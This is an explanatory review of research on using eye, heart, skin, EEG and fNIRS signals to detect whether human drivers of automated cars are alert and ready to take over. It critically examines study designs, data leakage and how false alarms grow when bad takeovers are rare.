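Pupils widen when people think hard and shrink when they are drowsy. They respond within about a second, and a camera can measure them without touching the person. But they respond much more strongly to light, so oncoming headlights, a tunnel or a bright web page could easily hide the effect of mental effort. Lohani and colleagues rate pupil size as highly applicable in the laboratory but not in real driving.

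Cameras can also measure how far the eyelids are open and how often someone blinks. A common measure of drowsiness is the share of time, often over about a minute, that the eyelids are at least 80% closed. Glare, dry air and sunglasses can interfere with these measurements, and people also lower their eyelids when they look down at a phone. A single long closure is still easy to interpret, because a person whose eyes are shut can't see the road.

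The same is true of gaze direction. Hakiminejad and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses that recorded it 100 times a second, and they counted a fixation when the gaze stayed within one degree for at least 200 milliseconds. Fixations were shorter when drivers were talking on the phone than when they had no other task. But a demanding memory task made no detectable difference, which suggests that people can be thinking hard about something else while their eyes move much as usual.

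### Slow drifts and sudden lapses

The usual time budget is seven seconds, and drivers take 2.72 seconds on average to take over. If a lapse begins as the budget starts to run, a monitor therefore has about four seconds to detect it and alert the driver. It has less time if the driver is slow or needs to steer carefully. The table compares the four seconds with the time each measure needs. The figures for heart rate, pupils and eyelids are approximate.

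| Measure | Delay in the body | Recording needed for one estimate | Could it catch a lapse within four seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | Almost none | 0.2 s for one fixation | Yes |
| Eyelid closure | Almost none | 1–2 s for a long closure; about 1 min for the share of time closed | Only a long closure |
| Pupil size | About 1 s | A few seconds | Perhaps, in steady light |
| EEG band power | Milliseconds | 3–30 s | Only with the shortest recordings |
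| Skin conductance | 1–3 s | Several seconds | Rarely |
| Heart rate | A few seconds | About 10 s | Unlikely |
| Heart rate variability | A few seconds | 1–5 min | No |
| fNIRS | 5 s or more to peak | 10–30 s | No |

The operator in Tempe looked down about six seconds before the car hit Elaine Herzberg. A camera that sounded an alarm after two seconds of looking down would have left the operator about four seconds to respond. If looking down had changed the blood oxygen in the operator's brain, the change might have been reaching its peak at the moment of impact.

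Averaging over a long recording also makes short lapses harder to detect. If the engagement index falls from 0.5 to 0.25 for three seconds, its 30-second average falls only to about 0.48, which would be hard to tell from ordinary variation.

Slow signals are much better suited to tracking slow changes. In the 40-minute drives in which people gradually missed more hazards, a 20-second delay would hardly have mattered, and researchers could have averaged many readings to reduce the noise. A slow sensor can also help before a takeover. If the man with the novel has been absorbed in it for 20 minutes, a reading from the past half-minute is nearly as useful as an instant one. A car with an adaptive time budget could use that reading to warn him earlier, if it could predict the takeover.

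Slow changes are also hard to measure, because sensors slip and warm up, and people shift in their seats. To remove these effects, Hakiminejad and colleagues filtered out fNIRS fluctuations slower than 0.009 Hz, or about one cycle every two minutes. They also filtered out fluctuations faster than 0.1 Hz, or one cycle every ten seconds, to remove breathing and heartbeat. These settings are sensible for comparing tasks that last about a minute, but they would blur a two-second lapse and remove most of a decline that took half an hour. Tracking that decline would require a different filter and another way to distinguish it from a slipping sensor.

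### One dataset, 38 answers

An fNIRS result depends on many choices, including which channels to discard, how to correct for movement and how to model the blood response. To find out how much these choices matter, Yücel and colleagues asked 38 research teams to test the same hypotheses on the same two datasets, and no two teams analysed the data in the same way.

In one dataset, people listened to speech, noise and silence, and the teams looked for responses across the whole group. Nearly 80% of the teams agreed on the group results overall. For example, 81% found that speech produced a response in the left auditory cortex, a result that earlier research strongly supports. The teams agreed less on whether speech produced a larger response there than noise did, with 58% finding that it did.

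In the other dataset, ten people tapped their fingers, and the teams looked for responses in each person separately. Tapping with the left hand should activate the motor cortex on the right side. Averaged across the ten people, only 44% of the teams reported this response. The average was 52% for the six people with the clearest signals and 31% for the other four. The taps lasted only two seconds, which makes the response weaker than in most fNIRS experiments, and the two datasets differed in other ways. Still, finger tapping is a very simple task, and a device that monitors an overseer has to work on an individual person.

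*Measuring Cortical Activity During Auditory Processing with Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy* summarises earlier studies in which the size of the signal varied between sessions, although its shape over time was similar, with correlations above 0.8. A signal-size threshold that suits an overseer in one session might therefore be wrong in another.

### People the software hasn't seen before

Researchers often train software to estimate workload from fNIRS and report its accuracy. That accuracy depends heavily on how they split the data into training and test sets.

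Khan, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative and critical study of EEGNet for fNIRS-driven cognitive load classification*, demonstrated this with recordings from 38 people who drove a simulator at night in heavy rain. The drivers also did an n-back task, in which people compare each item they hear with the one n steps earlier. The task had three levels of difficulty, so guessing the level would be right about a third of the time. The researchers cut the recordings into segments of 10, 20 or 30 seconds and used them to train EEGNet, a small neural network that other researchers had designed for EEG.

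When the researchers let the segments overlap and divided them randomly into training and test data, accuracy reached 100%. This was due to data leakage, because overlapping segments share part of the same recording and the network had already seen pieces of what it was tested on. Without overlap, accuracy was still as high as 97%, because segments from the same person appeared in both the training and test data. The network could have learned to recognise individual people's recordings instead of workload.

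The researchers then tested the network only on people whose data it had not been trained on. The best accuracy across dozens of combinations of settings was 56%, and a combination chosen in advance would probably do worse. Although 56% is clearly better than guessing, a monitor that misjudged an overseer's workload more than four times in ten would not be much use.

The largest comparison so far, *fNIRSAtlas* (Mäkelä and Ruotsalo, 2026), had similar results. It tested ten methods on 23 tasks with data from 375 people. The table gives the accuracy of the best method on each dataset that involved mental arithmetic or the n-back task.

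| Task | Guessing | Tested on new people | Trained on the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic or rest (four datasets) | 50% | 68.3–87.0% | 78.5–98.6% |
| Three n-back levels (two datasets) | 33% | 47.5–49.0% | 48.1–49.4% |
| Four n-back levels (one dataset) | 25% | 34.5% | 29.4% |

More complicated software did not solve the problem, as a simple linear method did about as well on new people as the best neural network. An earlier review had found that 26 of 32 studies reported better results from deep learning than from traditional methods, but the newer result suggests that many of those comparisons overstated deep learning's advantage.

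Training software on a person's own data helped it distinguish arithmetic from rest, and an employer could collect such data from its staff. But this training helped little or not at all in distinguishing levels of memory load. The dataset with four levels had only 16 segments per person, so longer recordings might give better results. Mäkelä and Ruotsalo also left out long tasks such as driving, and most participants were young adults. On current evidence, fNIRS can often show whether someone is doing mental arithmetic or resting, but it is much worse at showing how hard they are working.

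## What has fNIRS shown about people watching automated driving?

Supervising a car is a less clearly defined task than mental arithmetic, but researchers have looked for signs of it in the brain, usually by placing fNIRS sensors over the prefrontal cortex. This area behind the forehead is used for planning, paying attention and holding things in mind. The experiments are few and small. Of the 48 driving studies that Balters and colleagues reviewed, about half a dozen involved a car that drove at least partly by itself, and these had between 1 and 28 participants each.

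### Less activity when the car drives

In *Monitoring Driver Cognitive Load using Functional Near Infrared Spectroscopy in Partially Autonomous Cars*, Sibi, Ayaz and colleagues (2016) put 14 people in a simulated car that drove itself for three stretches of eight and a half minutes. They read during one stretch, watched a video during another and watched the car drive during the third. After each stretch, they had five seconds to take back control before another car cut in front of them or a pedestrian walked into the road.

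Sibi and colleagues found that prefrontal activity was lower when the car drove than when the participants did, at 7 of the 16 places where they measured it. Activity was also lower when people watched the car drive than when they read or watched a video, although the paper gives no significance test for this comparison. The researchers concluded that people who only monitor have too little to do. In an earlier experiment with the same design, drivers more often yawned and closed their eyes for long periods when monitoring than when they had something else to do.

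However, the participants reacted about equally fast to the hazards after all three activities. The researchers suggest that the slow, orderly handover gave everyone time to recover. With only 14 participants, they could also have missed a moderate difference. They timed reactions from the start of the hazard, after the handover was over, so the result is weak evidence about drivers who face both at once.

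The experiment also shows that if a simple brain monitor used low prefrontal activity as a sign of disengagement, it would sound an alarm while people were watching the road but not while they were reading.

Other experiments have also found low activity. According to *Applications of brain imaging methods in driving behaviour research* (2020), Tsunashima and Yanagisawa found that the frontal lobe was less active when drivers used adaptive cruise control, but they tested only four people. In *Learning-by-Doing* (2017), Balters, Sibi and colleagues reported that prefrontal activity fell as people spent longer in automated driving, and fell further at higher levels of automation. They called this habituation. It could be the start of complacency, or people may just have been getting used to the simulator.

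### As much activity as driving by hand

*Assessing Driver Cortical Activity under Varying Levels of Automation* (Sibi, Balters and colleagues, 2017) reported a different result from the reading and video experiment a year earlier. Its 28 participants drove for about seven minutes in each of three modes, passing eight slow cars each time. In manual mode, they changed lanes themselves. In the partly automated mode, they flicked the indicator and the car changed lanes. In the fully automated mode, the car also decided when to change lanes, and they only had to monitor it.

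Among the 25 people with usable data, prefrontal activity rose during lane changes in all three modes, even when the car did everything. It was as high in partly automated lane changes as in manual ones. Between lane changes, activity did not differ significantly across the modes, whereas the 2016 experiment had found less activity in automated driving.

The researchers overstated their findings when they concluded that drivers of partly automated cars "are as cognitively engaged as drivers of manually operated vehicles". The lane changes were 18-second episodes in which a slow car appeared and, in the partly automated mode, the driver had to respond. The drives had no other traffic and were too short to show what happens after an hour of watching. Novelty may also have affected the results, since several participants had never used such automation.

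Differences in data processing might explain some of the conflict between the two experiments. In 2017, the researchers filtered out changes slower than 0.01 Hz, which would have removed most of any steady difference between one seven-minute drive and the next. In 2016, they filtered out only fast changes, which would have preserved such a difference along with any sensor drift.

### The truck at the junction

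Perello-March, Burns and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?*, studied how people respond as the road becomes more dangerous. They recruited 23 people, but three dropped out with motion sickness and two more had brain recordings that were too noisy to use. Participants first rested in a dark, silent simulator for four minutes as a baseline. The car then drove them through suburbs and a busy city centre in heavy rain. Finally, a truck came out of a side road at 60 mph, and the car swerved and hit a garden fence.

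Oxygenated haemoglobin rose significantly above the resting level in two prefrontal areas when the car entered the city centre, but not during the rest of the city drive. When the truck appeared, haemoglobin levels rose in four areas by 1.1 to 1.5 standard deviations of the resting values. Participants also rated the crash as riskier than the drive, with median ratings of 5.5 and 3 out of 7.

Some of this rise may have come from blood flow in the scalp, which the researchers had no short-distance detectors to correct for. Deoxygenated haemoglobin also didn't fall significantly, though they consider it the less robust measure.

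Perello-March and colleagues conclude that the participants were "in the loop" and could have taken over if required. The experiment doesn't support this, because the researchers had told participants that they would not need to drive and that the car would never ask them to take over. It measured whether people noticed danger and felt at risk, but not whether they knew what to do about the truck.

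People who don't drive can have a similar response. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Driving risk cognition of passengers in highly automated driving*, tested 20 passengers in a simulator, only seven of whom had driving experience. The prefrontal signal differed between low-risk and high-risk moments when another car cut in from either side and when a pedestrian crossed the road, but not significantly when the car ahead braked hard. The researchers want the car to use such signals as a warning that its software has missed something. That is a reasonable use of a passenger's signals, but it doesn't require the passenger to be able to drive.

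### Town and country

If fNIRS can detect when someone has too little to do, it should at least distinguish an easy drive from a hard one. Two experiments tested this with people driving manually.

Bloomfield, Green and Gant (2021), in *Cerebral haemodynamics during simulated driving*, had 15 people drive for about 12 minutes each on country roads and in a city. The country roads had two cars a minute and no pedestrians, while the city had about 16 cars and 17 pedestrians a minute, plus junctions and roadworks. Prefrontal activity was higher on both routes than at rest, but did not differ significantly between them. The researchers suggest that averaging over the whole drive diluted the brief responses to junctions and obstacles. The drivers may also have found the two routes about equally demanding, but the researchers report no workload ratings that could test this.

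In *Shedding light on the prefrontal correlates of mental workload in simulated driving*, Geissler, Schneider and Frings (2021) had 22 drivers complete simulated city and country courses that took only 60 to 80 seconds on average. The drivers rated the city courses as clearly more demanding, and fNIRS showed more activity in all four prefrontal regions during those courses.

But this difference appeared only in deoxygenated haemoglobin, whereas Perello-March and colleagues found effects only in oxygenated haemoglobin. Either team would have missed its main result if it had recorded only the other measure, and a company designing a monitor would not know which to rely on.

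### What low activity could mean

If a driver's prefrontal activity drops after half an hour on the motorway, the road may have become easier, as the difference between city and country courses would suggest. The driver may also have got used to the automation, or he may trust it. In *Using fNIRS to Verify Trust in Highly Automated Driving* (2023), Perello-March and colleagues found that people who trusted an automated car had less prefrontal activity during hazardous events than people who distrusted it.

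Skill could also lower the signal. Manual lane changes produced a smaller response in Sibi and colleagues' 2017 experiment, which they attribute to people being used to driving manually. *Prefrontal Cortex Activation and Young Driver Behaviour* (Foy, Runham and Chapman, 2016) found less prefrontal activity in younger drivers than in older ones. A low signal could also mean that the driver is daydreaming or has given up trying to follow what the car is doing.

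A skilled driver on an empty road could probably take over well, while one who has given up probably could not. A car that warned both would annoy the skilled driver, who might then learn to ignore the warnings.

Comparing drivers with their own earlier readings would remove the effect of age and most of the effect of skill, and a road-facing camera could help account for traffic. But trust, habituation, daydreaming and giving up can all develop in the same person during the same drive, so a personal baseline would not tell them apart. Trust is especially hard to interpret because it may be justified, and someone who trusts a reliable car might still look up promptly when alerted to take over.

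Perello-March and colleagues infer from earlier studies that reliable automation lowers brain activity, and that the resulting underload leaves drivers without the mental capacity to take over well. The first claim has some support, although the 2017 lane-change experiment counts against it. The second is plausible, but lower activity during automated driving is not evidence for it, because someone who is using little mental capacity might have plenty to spare. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, drivers who felt they had more spare capacity took over faster.

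### The case for measuring it anyway

Perello-March and colleagues argue that supervising a car is mainly mental work, so recording only gaze, heartbeat and sweat misses much of it. For example, a driver can look at the road without taking anything in, so there is good reason to measure brain activity with fNIRS as well.

Automation also removes the usual evidence of how a driver is doing, because a person who isn't steering makes no steering errors to count. Sibi and colleagues point out that brain activity is one of the few things researchers can compare between manual and automated driving. Researchers can also record it continuously, without interrupting the drive to ask questions or relying on what people remember afterwards.

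Sibi and colleagues rule out everyday use of fNIRS in cars because the equipment is impractical, and Perello-March and colleagues think production cars are unlikely to have it soon. Sibi and colleagues would instead use it in the laboratory as a "ground truth" for cheaper and less intrusive sensors. Engineers could look for patterns in heart rate or breathing that accompany a change in brain activity, then put only the simpler sensors in the car.

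This is a strong case for fNIRS as a research tool, but a signal used as ground truth has to be better understood than the sensors it calibrates. If a heart monitor perfectly reproduced the prefrontal signal, its readings would be just as ambiguous. Engineers could instead calibrate the heart monitor directly against good and bad takeovers, and then they wouldn't need the brain signal.

### From brain activity to the takeover

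Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance?*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain but requires people to lie still in a scanner. Thirty people answered common-sense questions in the scanner until a message asked them to take over. They then pressed a key and watched a ten-second driving video. In half of the videos, the car was five seconds from hitting the vehicle in front.

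These dangerous videos produced more activity than the safe ones in five brain regions, including areas involved in seeing, judging distance and planning movement. The experiment shows how the brain responds to an approaching collision. It can't identify which drivers were ready for one, because the researchers compared scenes rather than drivers and analysed the brain's response after the request.

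The same paper describes a separate simulator experiment that tested early notice of takeovers, which requires no brain measurement. In it, 39 people played a mobile game while the car drove. When the car gave them 30 seconds' notice, they looked at the road about 0.4 seconds after the takeover request, compared with 2 seconds without the notice. Eight to 10 of the 39 pressed the takeover button before looking at the road when they had no early notice, but at most one did when they had it.

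Hakiminejad and colleagues at Villanova University combined fNIRS with real takeover requests. The 38 drivers had to deal with a pedestrian or a crashed car after talking on the phone, doing a memory task or doing neither. But the pilot paper shows fNIRS results from only one channel on one participant. That person's oxygenated haemoglobin rose clearly during the memory task, rose moderately during conversation, and held steady or fell with no task. Across the group, the tasks made no significant difference to takeover time for either hazard. The researchers left the link between brain activity and takeovers to later work.

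That work appeared in July 2026 as *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had fNIRS data from only 29 of the 38 drivers because of a mistake in data collection. They set out to test whether brain and body signs of low vigilance or high mental load would accompany slower or less stable takeovers. According to the abstract, the type of hazard was the main influence on takeovers, and the tasks had a smaller role. The abstract also reports that measures of drivers' internal states varied with the task, but it does not report that those measures predicted takeovers.

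The study's design makes such a link hard to detect or interpret. Azimi and colleagues timed each takeover from the driver's first control action until the hazard was cleared. A driver who froze for four seconds and then braked hard could therefore get a better score than one who responded at once and slowed down gently. The simulator recorded the controls only once a second. Every driver also met the pedestrian before the crashed car, so practice might explain part of the difference between the hazards.

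Of these researchers, only Azimi and colleagues tested whether a driver's prefrontal activity before a takeover request was related to how well that driver took over. Among the others, the 2016 experiment by Sibi and colleagues came closest, finding a difference in brain activity without a significant difference in reaction time. Comparing different tasks or hazards can't answer this question, because a task can change both the brain signal and the takeover without one predicting the other. Researchers would need to record many drivers doing the same thing on the same road, surprise them with a request, and check whether those with lower activity in the preceding half-minute took over worse.

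## Can the signals predict a bad takeover before it happens?

Du, Zhou and colleagues (2020) came close to running such a test in *Predicting Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, although they recorded gaze, heart rate and skin conductance rather than brain activity. They gave every driver the same kind of task, surprised them with takeover requests, and checked whether signals from the seconds before each request predicted how well the driver took over.

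The data came from two simulator experiments with 142 university students. While the car drove itself, the students did a visual memory task on a tablet for about 90 seconds, until a voice told them to take over. The ten best performers earned an extra $20, which gave the students good reason to concentrate on the tablet. Some takeovers required a lane change around an obstacle, and others required holding the lane, for example through a bend. The request came three to seven seconds before the hazard. Equipment faults spoiled the data from 13 people, which left 129 drivers and 828 takeovers.

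### Building the model

Du and colleagues tested how long a stretch of recording, or window, the model should use. They tried windows of 1 to 30 seconds, all ending at the moment of the takeover request, and chose 3 seconds. A window that ran past the request would include part of the takeover the model is supposed to predict.

They then summarised each window with 37 numbers, called features. Most were measurements of the driver, such as average heart rate, the number of blinks, the largest rise in skin conductance and the share of time spent looking at the road. Three described the situation: the amount of traffic, whether the driver would have to change lanes, and the time left before the hazard.

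Du and colleagues labelled a takeover bad if it ended in a collision, or if the driver was more than two standard deviations worse than average on any of three measures: reaction time, peak acceleration, and how close the car came to the obstacle or, where the driver had to stay in lane, how much the car wandered. This gave 109 bad takeovers and 719 good ones. The rule picks out unusual takeovers, which aren't always dangerous. If every driver had reacted half a second faster, it would still have labelled the same takeovers bad for reaction time.

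The best of the six methods the researchers tried was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, such as whether heart rate was above a certain value. A model trained mostly on good takeovers can score well by predicting "good" almost every time. To prevent this, the researchers deleted 300 good takeovers from the training data and created artificial bad ones by blending real bad ones.

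Finally, they divided the drivers into ten groups and tested the model on each group after training it on the other nine, so it was never tested on a driver it had trained on. This is the right test because the fNIRS workload model scored 97% on people in its training data but only 56% on new ones. The researchers chose the three-second window because it scored well on these same drivers, which inflates the result. But the average accuracy across all 30 windows was 82.8%, so the choice can't have made much difference.

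### What 84.3% accuracy hides

With the three-second window, the model had an accuracy of 84.3% and an F1 score (explained below) of 64.0%. A person who ignored the sensors and predicted a good takeover every time would be more accurate, with 719 of 828 predictions correct (86.8%), but would miss every bad takeover.

Accuracy is therefore a poor guide when one outcome is much more common than the other. Four other quantities are more useful:

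- The base rate is how common bad takeovers are. Here it is 109 out of 828, or 13%.
- Recall is the share of bad takeovers that the model catches.
- The false alarm rate is the share of good takeovers that the model wrongly predicts will be bad.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

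Du and colleagues report a precision of 64.5%, a recall of 63.9% and an accuracy of 84.3%. The precision and recall are inconsistent with that accuracy if they describe how well the model detected bad takeovers. In that case, the model would have caught about 70 of the 109 bad takeovers, missed 39 and raised about 38 false alarms. Those 77 mistakes in 828 takeovers would make the accuracy about 91%.

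The published figures do fit together if each is an average of one score for bad takeovers and one for good takeovers. Let r be the share of bad takeovers that the model identified correctly and s the share of good ones:

(r + s) / 2 = 0.639

(109r + 719s) / 828 = 0.843

The solution is r = 0.36 and s = 0.92. So the model caught about 36% of the bad takeovers, with a false alarm rate of about 8.4%. In whole takeovers, the calculation gives roughly these counts:

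| | Model predicted "bad" | Model predicted "good" |
|---|---|---|
| 109 bad takeovers | 39 | 70 |
| 719 good takeovers | 60 | 659 |

Of the 99 alarms, 39 (39%) were right, as were 659 of the 729 predictions of a good takeover (90%). As a check, the two percentages average 65%, very close to the published precision of 64.5%. The counts were calculated from rounded averages, so they could be off by a few.

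Drivers the model flagged were about three times as likely to take over badly as drivers in general, but it missed nearly two-thirds of bad takeovers.

### How much the driver's body adds

Du and colleagues also trained the model on parts of the data. The last row of the table is a calculation that assumes the same averaging over good and bad takeovers.

| Features | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
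| Situation only | 75.8% | 0.611 |
| Gaze, heart and skin only | 77.0% | 0.563 |
| Situation and gaze | 81.8% | 0.615 |
| Everything | 84.3% | 0.640 |
| None (always predicting "good") | 86.8% | 0.465 |

Three facts about the situation gave a better F1 score than all the measurements of the driver. Adding gaze to those facts raised F1 by only 0.004, and adding heart and skin signals raised it by another 0.025.

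The full model performed better than the others by a statistically significant margin. However, this result comes from comparing 30 repeats of the test on the same 828 takeovers. The result shows that the gain didn't depend on how the software happened to group the drivers, but not that the gain would recur with different drivers.

The gain may still be useful. A rough calculation from the accuracy and F1 scores suggests that the situation-only model caught about half of the bad takeovers and raised false alarms for about a fifth of the good ones. Adding the driver's signals would then have cut the false alarm rate by more than half, but the model would also have caught fewer bad takeovers. The signals seem to have helped mainly by identifying drivers who would take over well.

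A model can predict takeovers quite well without sensors. Du and colleagues describe one, published by Gold, Happee and Bengler in 2018, that used the time budget, the traffic, the lane, the driver's other task, the driver's age and how many takeovers the driver had already done. The researchers built it from 753 takeovers in six experiments and tested it on 729 from five others. It predicted takeover time, closeness to a collision and the probability of a crash accurately, and braking moderately well. Its scores are not comparable with those of Du and colleagues because it predicted different things, but predicting results in new experiments is harder than predicting them for new drivers in the same experiment. Anyone selling a sensor should have to show that it improves on a model like this.

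In the Villanova experiment too, takeover time depended more on the hazard than on the driver's task. Azimi and colleagues found that drivers took about 15 seconds to complete a takeover when a pedestrian appeared, and about 6.5 seconds less when the hazard was a crashed car. The phone conversation and the memory task each changed the time by less than half a second. The researchers modelled how each measurement varied with the task and the hazard, but did not use the signals to predict the takeover. Skin conductance also rose less often during the two tasks than with no task, the opposite of what they expected. A monitor using the textbook rule that sweat means mental effort would have wrongly indicated that drivers were working harder when they had no task.

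These results are encouraging for a car that can detect what is ahead of it. In a silent failure, though, the model lacks information about how much time is left and whether the driver will need to change lanes. It has to rely mostly on measurements of the driver's body, and its F1 score was lowest when it used those measurements alone.

### One bad takeover in a thousand

In the simulator, 13% of takeovers were bad. The share on real roads is unknown, but it would have to be far lower for anyone to allow such cars on sale. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000 and the model has the same recall and false alarm rate as before. Then 100,000 takeovers would include 100 bad ones, and the model would detect 36 of them. It would also raise false alarms for 8.4% of the 99,900 good ones, or about 8,400. Only 36 of the roughly 8,430 alarms, or 0.4%, would be correct.

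The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Precision, the share of alarms that are right, falls from 39% to 0.4% only because bad takeovers are rarer at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100, it would be about 4%. To make half of the alarms right at 1 in 1,000 without missing more bad takeovers, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 8.4% to about 0.04%. Only about 0.25% of the situation-only model's alarms would be right, so the sensors' reduction in false alarms matters.

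Whether 0.4% is acceptable depends on what the alarm does. Du and colleagues suggest that the car could respond with a richer warning that combines, say, sound and vibration. Giving this warning at one takeover in twelve would do little harm, and about a third of the drivers who would have done badly would get extra help. But if the warning does so little harm, the car could give it at every takeover and wouldn't need the model. If the alarm instead makes the car stop at the roadside, the car would stop more than 230 times for each stop that was needed.

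The model also makes only one prediction per takeover request. To guard against silent failures, a monitor would have to run the whole time. If it checked every three seconds, it would make 1,200 checks an hour, and a false alarm rate of 8.4% would produce about 100 false alarms. Engineers could require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but this would delay every warning and could miss a short lapse.

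These calculations may be too pessimistic about the worst cases. The drivers in the experiment were young, awake and a minute and a half into a memory game, and many of their bad takeovers were probably just clumsy. The rare disasters on real roads may involve people who are asleep or very drunk, which sensors could detect much more easily, but nobody can test that with data from these 109 takeovers.

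### Other models and their labels

Several other models' scores look similar or better. Braunagel, Rosenstiel and Kasneci (2017) used drivers' glances at the road, the type of task they were doing and human ratings of how complex the situation was. *DeepTake* (2020), a neural network by Pakdamanian and colleagues, used gaze, heart and skin signals, questionnaires and data from the car. Huang and Zhang's *EEG-Based Prediction of Driver Takeover Performance* (2024) used only EEG. The scores are accuracies at predicting takeover quality, and DeepTake's comes from *Learning From Drivers* by Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues (2026).

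| Model | Drivers | What made a takeover good or bad | Were the test drivers new? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braunagel and colleagues | 81 | Driving measures such as lane deviation | Du and colleagues, who describe the model, don't mention it | 79% |
| Du and colleagues | 129 | A collision, or driving far worse than average | Yes | 84.3% |
| *DeepTake* | 17 | How far the car moved sideways | Random split of the data | 83% |
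| Huang and Zhang | 69 | Three people's ratings of videos | The paper describes no separation by driver | 84.2% |

The four accuracies are close together, but they measure different things. In DeepTake, the driver had to swerve around an obstacle, and moving sideways by one to two lane widths counted as high quality. Staying in the lane counted as low, so a driver who braked calmly and stopped behind the obstacle would have received the lowest label.

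DeepTake's random split is a bigger concern. Each of the 17 drivers had 45 events in which they might need to take over, and the researchers randomly assigned 70% of the data to training, 15% to tuning and 15% to testing. The network was therefore almost certainly tested on drivers whose other takeovers were in its training data. It could have learned that a particular driver always swerves wide, which wouldn't help it predict how a new driver would take over.

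Huang and Zhang's labels are arguably the best of the four, because trained raters can recognise a sensible manoeuvre that a fixed threshold would penalise. Drivers in their study typed on a tablet until the takeover request, and the raters judged 199 takeovers to be high quality, 206 medium and 108 low. The model's accuracy on the low-quality takeovers, which matter most, was 68.9%.

Even that figure is probably too high. The researchers cut the 20 seconds before each takeover request into three-second slices starting one second apart, so each slice shared two-thirds of its data with the next. They don't mention keeping slices from the same takeover together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they put slices from the same takeover in both sets, the model was tested partly on takeovers it had already seen, the same kind of leak that gave an fNIRS model a perfect score.

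It is also unclear what the EEG model detected. Of its 15 most important features, 12 were in the beta band, and the top two came from an electrode above the right ear. Huang and Zhang link this pattern to the speed of thinking. But a chewing muscle lies under that electrode, so some of the beta activity may have come from the jaw. The researchers removed muscle activity by hand, which rarely removes all of it. Jaw clenching might even be a useful warning sign, but it can be detected without an EEG cap.

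### Weak links between signals and takeovers

In *An analysis of physiological responses as indicators of driver takeover readiness*, Deng, Gluck and colleagues (2024) looked directly for links between brain and body signals and takeover performance instead of training a model to find them. They recorded brain signals, heart rate and skin conductance in a simulator. Heart rate, skin conductance and the type of takeover event correlated slightly more strongly with reaction time and peak acceleration than the other measures did, but no single measure dominated. Much of what they describe happened during the takeover. Heart rate, for example, jumped at the start and quickly fell back, but this was a response to the takeover request, so it can't be used to predict a bad takeover.

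In *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues had 42 drivers each take over from the car 21 times while doing spoken arithmetic, memory or navigation problems. After each takeover, the drivers rated how hard they had been working and how much they had trusted the car just before the request. The researchers used a structural equation model, which estimates how variables influence one another, to trace paths from the body signals to the takeover.

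The study found no direct link between heart, breathing, skin or eye measurements and either the speed or the quality of the takeover. The measurements were linked to the takeover only indirectly, through trust and workload, and these links were tiny. The largest was between eye movements and takeover time. A difference of one standard deviation in eye movements went with a difference of only 0.056 standard deviations in takeover time, which is too small to be useful for judging an individual driver.

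The two-minute window may explain some of this, since it would blur any change in the last few seconds. A structural equation model of this kind also fits straight-line relationships, whereas a random forest can detect combinations, such as a high heart rate that matters only in heavy traffic. Even so, the result suggests why prediction is hard. Wang and colleagues think that models like the one by Du and colleagues may be estimating drivers' psychological states. If so, any error in estimating the state from the signal is added to the error in predicting the takeover from the state.

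### Drowsiness is easier to label

Some newer models predict something simpler than the quality of a takeover. *From prediction to prevention* (2026), for example, covers only takeover time, using data from 44 drivers on simulated motorway ramps and eye tracking to estimate their workload. The pooled experiments showed that a slow takeover can also be a careful one, so takeover time alone is not a measure of quality.

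Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrowsyDG-Phys*, predicted drowsiness from heart, skin and breathing signals. Their work is a useful comparison because they tested the model both on new people and on experiments it hadn't seen. In their four sets of recordings, drivers were drowsy for different reasons: lack of sleep, mental fatigue, a monotonous drive, or a warm or stuffy car. Accuracy was 88.4% on new people in a familiar experiment and 78.5% when they trained the model on three sets and tested it on the fourth.

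The second figure is closer to what a car maker would face, but it still overstates performance. The researchers stopped training when accuracy on the test recordings peaked, and a car maker would have no way of knowing when that was. The share of drowsy moments the model caught also varied, from more than 90% in two of the sets to only 62% and 64% in the other two.

Simpler methods often failed on an unfamiliar experiment by giving every driver the same label. One of them labelled every driver in the monotonous drive as drowsy and was right 75.6% of the time, because drivers were drowsy that often. The new model was right 81.8% of the time on the same recordings, but it labelled drivers as drowsy in 43% of the moments when they were awake.

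Takeover models may well lose as much accuracy outside the laboratory. Mostafavi and colleagues cite evidence that these models often fail with unfamiliar scenarios or groups of drivers. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) likewise warns that a trained model may be brittle when a driver reacts unusually or the hazard is new. A warning would be most valuable in those situations.

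### The same person a week later

Even a model trained on one person can fail with that person on another day. *Retrospective on the First Passive Brain-Computer Interface Competition on Cross-Session Workload Estimation* (Roy, Hinss and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that researchers ran in 2021 to test how badly such models fail. A passive brain–computer interface estimates a person's mental state from brain signals without the person doing anything to control it.

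Fifteen people came to the laboratory three times, a week apart, and did a task that NASA developed to resemble a pilot's work. In the easy version, they kept a moving target centred and watched gauges and warning lights. The medium version added fuel tanks to manage, and the hard version added radio messages to answer and made the target move faster. The organisers gave competitors each person's EEG from all three days, but revealed the difficulty levels only for the first two. The competitors had to work out the level for each two-second piece of the third day's recording.

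Guessing would be right a third of the time. The best of the ten valid entries was right 54.3% of the time, the second best 48.2%, and three did no better than guessing. Those three were large neural networks that had worked very well when their designers trained them on data from one of the first two days and tested them on the other. The organisers suspect there was too little data to train networks of that size. The winning team used a simpler method based on how the signals at different electrodes rise and fall together, and chose the best electrodes for each person.

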